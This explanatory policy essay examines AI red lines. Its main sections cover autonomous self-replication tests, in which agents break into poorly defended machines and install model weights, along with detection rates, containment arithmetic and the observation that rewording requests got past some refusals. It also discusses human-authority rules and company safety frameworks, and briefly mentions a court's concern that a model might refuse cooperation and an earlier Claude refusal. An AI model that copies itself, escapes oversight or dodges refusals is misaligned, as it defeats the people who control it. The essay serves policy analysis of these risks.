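The best of the seven models AISI first tested scored above 50 percent on 15 of the 20 task families, and on nine of them when tested only on the hardest versions of the tasks. The score is the chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, so a model that succeeds in only 7 percent of single attempts scores about 50 percent. The models were good at renting computers through providers' websites. They failed completely at a simulated identity check, and they struggled to get model weights past realistic defenses or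 to set up copies that would last.

AISI concludes from these tests that a model that can't do the component tasks probably can't replicate, but one that can do them all might still fail to replicate. If each of four steps had an independent 80 percent chance of success, for instance, all four would succeed in only 41 percent of attempts.

Success rates on AISI's replication tests rose from under 5 percent to over 60 percent in two years, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. AISI noted that the improvements came "only in controlled, simplified environments" and that models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions. It added that there was not yet evidence of any model trying to replicate spontaneously.

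### What changed in 2026

Air and colleagues, at the research group Palisade, removed one of the conditions that made the task easier in the Fudan experiments. Their agents received no password for the second machine and had to break into it. The table shows the results for closed models, and its last column counts a refusal to attempt the task as a failure.

| Model | Released | Working copies, excluding refusals | Share of all runs |
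|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 of 36 (6%) | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 of 37 (16%) | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 of 36 (81%) | 72% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 of 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0 of 85 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 of 36 (33%) | 15% |

The researchers had no access to the closed models' weights, so those models installed an open model from Alibaba's Qwen family instead of copying themselves. The 81 percent figure measures how well Opus 4.6 can break in and install another developer's model. Doing so would breach the Beijing clause only if the Qwen model's abilities counted as similar to those of Opus 4.6. Open models did copy themselves, and the best, Qwen3.6-27B, succeeded in 33 percent of the runs it did not refuse.

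The targets were easy because each had one deliberate weakness and none of the defenses a company would normally have, and the agents knew which machine to attack. Air and colleagues think finding vulnerable machines with suitable processors is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory, but they did not test whether the agents could do this.

In October 2026, Anthropic reported tests of whether models could find, enter and run on poorly secured household devices. Models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could complete many of the steps but struggled with the whole sequence, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the sequence in simplified tests that left out some security barriers. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* reports that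 GLM-5.2 was the only open model to complete the sequence in these tests, and that 15 cheap Android TV boxes together could run a relatively large model, though slowly.

Anthropic projected that small models would be able to replicate on their own by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with the open ones it was warning about, but its projection is consistent with the trend in results from Palisade, a separate organization.

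### Has somebody already crossed the line?

Pan and colleagues write that existing AI systems can self-replicate, a capability widely recognized as a red line. Air and colleagues conclude that autonomous self-replication "is no longer hypothetical". Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* reports that Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, said the world was rapidly approaching a point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI. In the same article, Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert who was not involved in the research, valued the work but compared its test environments to "soft jelly". He thought the results might look much less frightening in a company with even moderate monitoring.

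Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) take a third view in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They graded 19 studies of dangerous properties by how well each measured what it claimed to and how far its results would carry over to real use. They rated the evidence on autonomous replication "speculative" because the Fudan experiments and RepliBench gave conflicting results. Their review covers models released up to mid-2025, so it excludes the large gains in the table above.

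Those two studies conflict less than they seem to. The Fudan group asked whether a system could copy itself once it had a machine to copy itself to, and AISI also asked whether it could pay for a machine, get into it and stay there. In early 2025, a system could easily have been able to do the first but not the rest. Palisade has since shown that agents can get into an undefended machine. Little is known about how they would do against real defenses, or over months instead of hours.

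Researchers may be unable to provide proof of self-replication from outside the laboratory. Uuk and colleagues point out that highly realistic tests of the most dangerous properties may be unachievable under responsible research practices. The first conclusive evidence of replication in the wild would probably come from an accident or a crime.

Much of the disagreement comes from the words "should be able to" in the Beijing clause, which make the line a capability threshold. By that wording, some open models have very likely crossed it, unless a poorly defended target counts as assistance. The signatories also wanted developers to demonstrate that their systems would not cross the line, and it is hard to see how the maker of Qwen3.6-27B could do that now.

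If the line forbids copying without approval, no AI is known to have crossed it outside a test. Anthropic says that no fully autonomous "rogue replicator" exists today, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic warns small AI models may soon self-replicate on smart home devices*. Common Dreams reports that Anthropic also says Claude did not copy itself out in the break-ins the company disclosed in July 2026. These statements are some evidence, but a well-hidden copy would go unreported.

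Researchers who announce that the line has been crossed want people to act, but if governments and companies carry on as before, everyone learns that crossing it has no consequences. This risk is a reason to be precise about which line a laboratory result has crossed.

### Why the capability has no natural stopping point

A regulator who based a threshold on these test results would have to choose a number. Claude models' scores rose from 6 to 16 to 81 percent in nine months. A limit of 50 percent would have fallen between the last two scores, but it wouldn't correspond to any real-world change, and a developer whose model scored 52 percent could reasonably argue for raising it.

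The success rate also depends on the test. The model that succeeds in 81 percent of runs against a machine with one deliberate weakness might succeed in none against a well-defended bank. The rate also depends on whether refusals count as failures. GPT-5.4 declined more than half of its runs, so its success rate was 15 percent with refusals included and 33 percent without them. Air and colleagues found that rewording a request could get around some models' refusals.

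Pan and colleagues found what looks like a natural threshold for self-replication, but it might well have been lower if they had given each system a hundred trials instead of ten. Only models that scored above 39 on LiveBench, a general test of ability, replicated. A system that succeeds one time in twenty will fail all ten trials about 60 percent of the time, so a capability that rises smoothly from zero would also seem to appear suddenly.

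Drawing the line at any unapproved copy avoids these arguments. The freight company's safety officer only has to check the running agents against her list of approved ones, without estimating a success rate or deciding how realistic a test was. But she checks once each morning, and at the speeds Palisade measured, one unapproved copy could make many others overnight.

### Finding the copies

O'Reilly thinks the size of the files would give a replicator away, because it would have to send 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new machine. Air and colleagues agree that detection is possible in principle, but add that large transfers are routine in companies that work with AI and that the agents they tested did not move files in any consistent way. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, while they cite a median of ten days for a company to detect an intrusion.

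How much this delay matters depends on how fast the copies multiply. If each copy makes b new ones each day and defenders remove a fraction m of all copies each day, the total shrinks only when (1 + b)(1 − m) is less than 1.

| How often each copy makes another | Share that defenders must clear each day |
|---|---|
| Every ten days | More than 9% |
| Every day | More than 50% |
| Every hour | All but about one in 17 million |

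Anthropic expects replicators on household devices to spread slowly, which would put them near the top of this table. That would make them easier to contain, but someone would still have to clear 9 percent of the infected TV boxes every day, and it isn't clear who would do that. According to Cybernews, one botnet, a network of hijacked devices, included more than 1.8 million Android devices in 2025. If 15 boxes can run one model, a network of that size could hold 120,000 copies, assuming all the devices were suitable, which they probably weren't. In ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026), Anthropic advises making systems harder to infect but also preparing for a world where replicators "are here to stay".

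Prevention is more practical for closed models. Their weights sit on servers that the developer controls, so the developer can monitor outgoing transfers. It could also automatically block any transfer of weights without a recorded approval and suspend the agent that attempted it. The developer has a commercial reason to respond, because an escaped model is a valuable product it has lost.

Open weights have no such exit to monitor. In some of the Palisade runs, agents downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public website for sharing models, instead of copying them from their own machine. That download would be one among many on the site. Nobody could recall the weights afterward, and there is no worldwide list of approved copies to compare with those running. IDAIS recommended that governments register models and training runs above certain thresholds, but a register of models doesn't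 show how many copies of each should exist.

For open models, therefore, the last dependable time to act is before the developer publishes the weights. A government could require replication tests at that point, but it would again face the problem of choosing a numerical threshold. It might be able to set a cautious one, since a developer can publish weights later but cannot withdraw them.

If an AI copies itself onto a machine without approval, the machine's owner will usually want to remove the copy, much as an army attacked with gas wants to retaliate. But an owner who finds the copy useful might keep it. For example, if an agent at a freight company copied itself to a spare server and cleared a backlog, the managers might approve the copy afterward and backdate the approval. The rule should therefore say that copying without prior approval is a violation even if someone approves it later.

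### From statement to law

The European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, a guide to complying with its AI Act, lists loss of control among four systemic risks that must be assessed and mitigated. Uuk and colleagues list autonomous replication as a property relevant to that risk. A duty to assess replication is not a ban on unapproved copies, because a company could satisfy it by testing for replication and recording the result.

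Company policies have moved away from treating autonomous replication as a clear line. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic first listed it among the capabilities that would trigger stronger safeguards, then reduced it to a checkpoint in 2024 and dropped it from those thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved autonomous replication from the categories it tracks to those it researches, so the capability no longer holds up a release. Both companies made these changes while models' measured success at replication was rising.

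Criminal law already covers some cases of self-replication, since breaking into another person's computer is a crime in many countries. But those laws were written for human intruders, and a prosecutor generally has to show that a person meant to break in. That may be impossible if an agent copied itself while doing another job. The laws also wouldn't apply if the agent had rented the machine honestly, with a budget its managers had given it.

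A ban on the copying itself could make the operator responsible for every separate copy its systems create, whether or not anyone intended it. The operator would have to name a person who approves each copy and keep a list that inspectors could compare with what is running. Operators would then have a reason to look for unlisted copies before an inspector did, although a heavy penalty might also tempt them not to report the ones they found. A lower penalty for prompt reporting would reduce that temptation, as long as the operator still had to shut the copy down.

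## Can some authorities be kept from AI?

Unlike a ban on copying, which restricts what a machine does, an authority line reserves a decision for people, so nobody has to test a model to apply it. For example, if only a judge may sentence a defendant, a sentence that no judge has signed breaches the line.

Governments and companies have tried to reserve certain decisions for humans, from launching a nuclear weapon to firing a taxi driver. Few of their rules specify what the person making the decision must do besides sign.

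### The decision to use nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the words of the American summary. The statement has no exceptions, but nothing enforces it. Neither country can inspect the other's command system, and Biden left office two months later. The two governments have since begun setting up an AI hotline, but they have not made the statement a treaty.

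In the defense authorization act for 2025, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear weapons. This policy guides officials, but violating it is not an offense. A bill introduced in 2023 would have denied funding to any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but Congress did not pass it. In 2022, the United States, Britain and France made a similar promise. Russia has not publicly done so. The United States and Russia both voted against a resolution on AI in nuclear command that the UN General Assembly adopted in late 2025.

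These promises focus on the decision itself and leave room for AI in much of what leads up to it. General Anthony Cotton, who then commanded US nuclear forces, said in October 2024 that AI would improve decision-making but must never make the decisions. Under such a promise, software could still sort the satellite data, estimate whether an attack is real and rank the possible responses. Ronald Reagan complained that a president might have six minutes to decide how to react to a blip on a radar screen. In that time, a president could choose among the options presented but could hardly check the analysis behind them.

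The line still has a fair chance of holding, because few leaders would want a machine that could start a nuclear war without them. The temptation to cross it is greatest for a government that expects a first strike to kill its leaders before they can respond. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for that situation in the 1980s. Its designers considered making it fully automatic but decided that officers in a bunker would have to send the launch order. However, unlike the norm against using nuclear weapons, this line has no public record of compliance to preserve, and other countries might not find out if a government removed the officers.

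### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

Armies have much more to gain from autonomous weapons. A drone that needs no operator, for instance, keeps working when the enemy jams its radio link.

Christof Heyns, a UN human rights expert, raised the subject in a 2013 report. Talks began in Geneva the next year, Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation told Mark Leon Goldberg. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers.

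Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) describes the weapons as selecting and attacking targets without human intervention. A person activates the weapon but may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. If an officer launches fifty drones with one decision, it isn't obvious that he has made a separate decision about each drone. Approving self-replication raises the same difficulty.

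The International Committee of the Red Cross wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the others. The ban on targeting people would be clearer, because an inspector with access to a weapon's software could check what kinds of target it accepts, while inspectors enforcing a ban on unpredictable weapons would have to judge how much uncertainty is too much. The ban on targeting people would still leave a gap, since a weapon that accepts only trucks as targets will also kill their drivers.

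The convention's seventh review conference ended in the early hours of 21 November 2026 without agreeing to negotiate a binding treaty. Halfway through the week, the Stop Killer Robots coalition had counted 98 states in favor of one (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). A month earlier, according to Anews, 163 states, or 84 percent of the UN's members, had backed a call for negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly. But the convention works by consensus, so a few objectors can block everyone else. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, lists the United States among the opponents of a mandate to negotiate a ban. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* lists Russia among the opponents of binding rules. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate",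 so experts have a mandate to "develop" an instrument instead.

The experts have two years to do so and to recommend whether it should be binding. They had already agreed on elements of a possible instrument before the conference. The UN secretary-general had wanted a treaty finished by the end of 2026.

In the meantime, each country follows its own policy. The US policy, a directive last revised in 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each strike, and it lets a senior official waive its review process when there is an urgent military need.

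The countries that want a treaty could also write one without the objectors, as other countries did for anti-personnel mines in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty, and five members near Russia have withdrawn since 2025 because they wanted mines for defense. A ban on autonomous weapons would face the same pressure in a war with an enemy that used them.

### "Solely" automated

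The European Union has limited automated systems' authority over more ordinary decisions since 2018. Article 22 of its data protection law gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A bank's refusal of a loan is one such decision. Regulators can fine a company up to 4 percent of its worldwide turnover for violations.

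There are three exceptions. A company may automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorizes it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still give their side, contest the result and demand that a human step in.

The word "solely" is the weak point of Article 22, because companies could easily escape the rule if one click by an employee were enough to exempt a decision. European regulators anticipated this, and their guidance requires a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the result. An Amsterdam appeal court applied the idea in 2023, in a case about drivers whom Uber had dismissed for suspected fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their part was little more than symbolic and treated the dismissals as automated. In the same year, the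 EU's highest court ruled that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it, so a lender can't avoid the rule by leaving the calculation to another company.

Legislators, by contrast, have been loosening the restrictions. Britain, which had kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, replaced it under a 2025 act whose main provisions took effect in February 2026. British companies may now automate most significant decisions as long as they tell people, let them object and provide a human review on request. The old restrictions now apply mainly to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. The act also defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", which makes it harder to avoid the rules by having a person click to approve each decision, but courts will have to decide what is meaningful. In November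 2025 the European Commission proposed a smaller change, which would let a company use the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision.

California's legislature passed a bill in 2025 that would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or fire someone. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October, objecting to its "unfocused notification requirements". If an employer relied primarily on the software, the bill would have required a person to examine its output and other evidence, such as the employee's work records. "Primarily" covers far more cases than "solely", but people can dispute how much weight a manager gave the software, and usually only the manager knows.

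### Offices an AI may not hold

Some American states have passed laws to keep AI from becoming a legal person, which can own property, make contracts and sue in its own name, as a company can. Idaho did so in 2022 with a law under which AI, animals and features of the environment "shall not be granted personhood". North Dakota followed in 2023 and Utah in 2024. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also bar AI systems from serving as company directors, officers or managers. Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, already requires every corporate director to be a natural person.

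These lines are sharp, have almost no exceptions, and are easy to enforce, because a court or registrar only has to refuse to recognize the appointment. They also keep responsibility with people. If an AI system could own the company that ran it, its operators could blame the system, which nobody can imprison, and switching the system off might mean taking away somebody's property.

Shawn Bayern, a law professor, has argued that people can get around legal limits on AI's authority by using a limited liability company. A person sets up the company, writes an operating agreement that binds it to act on a program's output, and then withdraws as its last member. The program then in effect controls the company, which is a legal person. Other lawyers doubt that courts would allow this, partly because many states dissolve a company that has no members.

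Albania went in the opposite direction, at least in its announcements. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, an AI system, as a minister who would take charge of public procurement and free it of corruption. The president's decree made Rama responsible for creating and running the "virtual minister", so he remains answerable for what it does. Diella holds no office in law, so a ban on AI ministers would not have stopped him from giving it the work. In December 2025 prosecutors put the head of the state agency that developed Diella under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders. The case is a reminder that people who control the software that makes a decision can still influence the result.

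### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 an AI company tried to impose authority lines on a government. American defense agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, under terms that always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes what happened next, mostly from undisputed facts.

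In the fall of 2025, the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would either declare it a supply chain risk, which would cut it off from defense work, or use emergency powers to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth then designated the company a supply chain risk under two statutes.

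Anthropic did not claim that AI should never hold these authorities. In *Anthropic statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions*, its chief executive allowed that fully autonomous weapons may prove critical to national defense, but argued that today's systems are not reliable enough. His line was therefore closer to a capability threshold, which he might move once the models improved. On surveillance, he was more worried that AI could combine harmless pieces of data into a picture of anyone's life, in ways existing law did not foresee.

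The government's supporters also have a serious argument. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, writes that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but the military faces real uncertainty if a supplier reserves control over lawful uses. Elected officials, unlike company executives, answer to voters for decisions about war. Anthropic agreed that operational decisions belong to the military, but maintained that its two exceptions concerned broad areas of use.

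The company sued in two courts, and they reached different results.

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct the statute covers | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the government, 25 September, by two votes to one |
| Position in early December | Permanent injunction against the designation | Designation in force while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

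The California judge found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its criticism, and had denied the company due process. The appeals court in Washington read the other statute as requiring no hostile intent. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority thought it reasonable to worry that a model might refuse to cooperate during an operation. The majority's evidence included Claude's earlier refusal to answer some researchers' questions at one agency. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority also concluded that the designation resulted from Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not from its public advocacy.

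The department can therefore still make its contractors remove Claude from defense work. On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

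Anthropic kept its line, but the line was weak from the start. The restrictions existed only in a contract. Anthropic could not enforce them through the software or directly see how the department used Claude, so it might never have learned of a breach. The department also had other suppliers. Hegseth told Anthropic that those suppliers had never raised such concerns, a tactic much like telling one nation that its neighbors have already agreed to sell their land. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, but they acted in a personal capacity and could not bind their employers.

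OpenAI's own agreement with the department lets it use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes". The models may not direct autonomous weapons on their own where a law, a regulation or the department's own policy requires a person in control, according to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War*. OpenAI says it can verify compliance because the models run only in the cloud, with its own safety software. That is better detection than Anthropic had. But the department writes its own policy, so on a plain reading it could narrow the prohibition by revising a directive. OpenAI has claimed that the contract locks in the current law on autonomous weapons, but *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) argues that the published wording doesn't do this.

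### When a person signs and the machine decides

Any of these lines can be formally observed while the authority it reserves for people passes to a machine. This happens when a person still approves each strike, loan or dismissal but no longer makes the decision.

A Fox News headline from April 2026 reports that the US military was using advanced AI tools in the conflict with Iran and that humans made the final decisions. We can learn little about human control from that assurance without knowing how long people spent on each decision and how often they said no. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972, citing unnamed intelligence officers, reported that some of them had spent about 20 seconds on each target an AI system recommended in Gaza. The Israeli military disputed the magazine's account.

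Health insurance provides a better-documented example. ProPublica reported in 2023 that, over two months, doctors at the insurer Cigna had signed rejections for more than 300,000 claims flagged by software, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of work in total, compared with 25,000 hours at five minutes a claim. Cigna replied that the process was meant to speed up payment of routine claims.

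Slower reviewers defer to machines too. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with advice they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some of the advice wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
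| Very experienced | 82% | About 45% |

Experience helped, but even the best group got most of the misleading cases wrong.

AI agents now ask for approval far more often than any radiologist's software does. Anthropic reported in 2026 that people using its programming agent, Claude Code, approved 93 percent of its requests for permission. In a separate study, it found that new users let the agent run without asking in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They may have stopped approving every step and started watching for trouble instead, which could well be better supervision. The freight company's managers would have described their second permission in roughly the same way.

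A low refusal rate doesn't prove that nobody is checking. Suppose the freight company's agents make 5,000 requests a month and 100 of them are harmful. An attentive engineer refuses those 100, while an inattentive one refuses 100 at random, of which about two are harmful. Both approve 98 percent. The company could tell them apart by adding 50 requests it knows are harmful, since the attentive engineer would refuse most of them and the inattentive one would refuse about one.

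A high rate of refusals also does not prove that review is working. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied American judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10 percent did better than the algorithm.

These findings weaken the claim that a human signature makes decisions more accurate. The case for an authority line should instead rest on people still being able to change course if the system turns out to be wrong or to serve somebody else's interests.

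### When formal authority can still be used

Someone might reply that even a signature given without real review is worth protecting, because it keeps a legal way for people to take the power back. An official who still has the legal authority to decide can start using it again at any time without anyone's permission, but if the law has given the decision to an AI, somebody has to change the law first.

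The Uber drivers' case supports this reply. Because the law reserved such decisions for people, the drivers had grounds to sue when people stopped making them. A similar but slower case occurred in Australia. From 2016, the government used software that spread welfare recipients' yearly income evenly across the year, and it claimed on that basis that many of them owed money. Officials had stopped most human checking. In 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt calculated this way had no legal basis, and it later agreed to a settlement worth about A$1.8 billion. The courts could undo the debts because the software never had legal authority to create them, but by then the government had been sending demands for three years.

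Monarchies show the limits of the reply. British monarchs still assent to every act of Parliament, and none has refused since 1708. In 1990 King Baudouin of Belgium refused to sign a law legalizing abortion. The cabinet declared him unable to reign and enacted the law without him, and parliament restored him within two days. He had the formal power to withhold his signature, but the people around him no longer treated it as a power he could use. Similarly, if an engineer suddenly rejects half of the agents' requests, her company may transfer the approvals to someone quicker.

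So the reply works when the signer has her own information, enough time and protection from anyone who would replace her for refusing. Stanislav Petrov had at least his own information in September 1983, when a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. He knew the system was new and thought five missiles were too few for a first strike, so he correctly reported a false alarm. An officer who saw only the system's estimate of its own reliability would not have had these reasons to doubt it.

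The decision must also be reversible, as when a court cancels a debt years later. Nobody can recall a ballistic missile, so formal authority over a launch is only as effective as the review before it.

The hardest requirement for gradual delegation is that the organization can still manage without the system. The freight company's managers can legally withdraw all six permissions in an afternoon, but they will not do it if nobody remembers how to take a booking by hand. They could keep withdrawal practical by handling bookings without agents for one day every quarter, and by restoring some staff or removing some permissions whenever that day went badly. Customers would notice the delays, so the managers should schedule these days a year ahead.

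## What happened when AI companies reached their own thresholds?

Since 2023, several AI developers have published rules on when they would hold a model back. Unlike companies that only use AI agents, these developers would have to stop work on the product they sell. By 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both had models at or near the thresholds in their own rules.

A company safety framework usually has three parts: a capability threshold, a test of whether a model has reached it, and a measure the company promises to take if the model has. In remarks for Britain's 2023 AI safety summit, Anthropic explained why such rules can't simply use dates. It said the computing power available for AI was growing eightfold a year, which made general improvement predictable, but it was very difficult to predict when a model would acquire a particular skill.

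Anthropic's precommitment worked roughly as designed in May 2025. The company could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. It therefore released the model with the stricter safeguards its policy required at that threshold. The safeguards were ready, so Anthropic did not have to pause.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

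Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted models into safety levels with safeguards for each, in September 2023. PC Gamer quotes the company as saying the policy would require it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. Semafor describes the old policy as a binary trigger that would stop training at a certain threshold unless the company could be certain that the AI would be safe.

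The pledge survived revisions in October 2024 and in March and May 2025, listed in the changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). But with each major version, competition became a better excuse for loosening it, although each change looks modest next to the one before. In 2023, Anthropic envisaged relaxing its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and only after consulting governments. The 2024 version let it consider weaker safeguards if any other developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Under version 3.0, in effect since 24 February 2026, Anthropic no longer promises to pause when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

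Anthropic also changed one safeguard shortly before having to meet it. On 14 May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, the company narrowed the required security standard to exclude theft by employees who already had access to systems that process model weights. Such theft is very hard to prevent, so the change may have been sensible. But outsiders could not tell whether the company had found a mistake in the standard or had run out of time to meet it.

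Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call version 3.0 the policy's most significant update yet. In some ways it requires more of the company. Anthropic now publishes reports on the risks of its models and a roadmap of its safety work, and the policy has rules for choosing outside reviewers and giving them access. It also recommends safety measures for the whole industry.

Anthropic (2026) wrote that the new version was meant to keep what had worked and make the company's decisions more transparent and accountable. According to Firstpost, the company also told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor reports that an executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", and that a board member preferred flexible responses to binding the company in advance.

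Automated tests were also becoming less useful for showing that a model was below a threshold. Earlier that month, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, which was one of its thresholds. According to the model's system card, it scored so high on most automated tests that the tests could no longer rule this out, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Five first answered that the model could already replace such a researcher, or probably could within three months with better tools. Anthropic went back to those five, found that they had been judging a different threshold or were more doubtful on reflection, and recorded the result as none out of 16. It does not appear to have questioned the 11 who said no, so the follow-up could only lower the count.

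In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and asks why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic can't. One critic recalled employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy was a binding precommitment. A defender of the new version accepted that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

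Anthropic's best argument is that a company that stops alone may let a less careful one take the lead. Anthropic had hoped that others would copy its policy, and by 2026 it knew more about how far they would go. But it could have foreseen in 2023 that competitors might not wait. A promise to pause is mainly useful when a company has strong reasons to keep going, and the most obvious reason is the risk of losing ground to rivals. If Anthropic always meant the pledge to depend on what others did, it should have named the rivals and the conditions at the start, so that those rivals could have made matching pledges.

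### What "Critical" required at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) rated models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas, including cybersecurity. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced it in April 2025 and kept only the high and critical ratings. Both versions refer to zero-day exploits, attacks that use flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
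|---|---|---|
| Critical in cybersecurity | Develops zero-day exploits of every severity "across all software projects" without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a broad goal | The first test now covers "many hardened real-world critical systems"; the second is unchanged |
| Further development | Only if safeguards bring the risk down to high or below | Halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard; they must then "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
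| Release | Only if safeguards bring the risk down to medium or below | Only if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| If a rival is less careful | No provision | OpenAI may lower its own safeguards, on conditions |

The revision made the Critical threshold easier to reach. The first of the old criteria might never have applied, because it is hard to imagine a test showing that a model can break into all software. But the revision also made it harder to check whether OpenAI had done enough afterward. The 2023 version set a maximum rating for the risk that remained after safeguards, while the new requirement to "sufficiently minimize" risk is a matter of judgment. OpenAI claimed in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it had strengthened the requirements behind that phrase. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique, calls the new structure more sensible but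 objects that the sections on safeguards don't specify a level of assurance, so the document "isn't much of a commitment".

The halt clause was clearer, but it referred to a Critical standard that OpenAI had not yet written. OpenAI had no Critical models at the time and expected to update the framework before it had one.

The framework also had a Critical threshold for AI that improves itself, and it defined one way to reach it almost numerically. A model would qualify if it produced a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustained that pace for several months. If "several" means three, OpenAI would have made about fifteen months of progress at the 2024 rate before it could confirm that the model had reached the threshold. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator and pairs it with an earlier one, a superhuman research agent, which people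 would have to identify by judgment.

The rival clause applies if OpenAI can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must then publicly acknowledge any reduction in its own safeguards, judge that the reduction does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer. The last condition limits reductions only relative to the rival, so if other companies had similar clauses, the least careful developer would determine how careful the others had to be. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 10 on some scale, a second company's rate 6 and a third company's rate 2. If the third company released a High or Critical system, this condition would let OpenAI go down to 3, and a similar clause would let the second company do the same.

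In both versions, OpenAI's own leaders decide. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and recommends what to do. Under the 2023 version, leadership appointed the group's members and could act without the group, although the board could reverse a decision. Under the 2025 version, automated tests have pass marks fixed in advance, but the group weighs all the evidence and makes a "holistic judgment" on whether a model has reached a threshold.

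### From the warning to the release

OpenAI's 2023 framework describes a hypothetical case in which staff forecast that a model will reach the Critical level in cybersecurity within six months. OpenAI then stops training the model until safeguards reduce the risk, and an independent auditor confirms the reduction.

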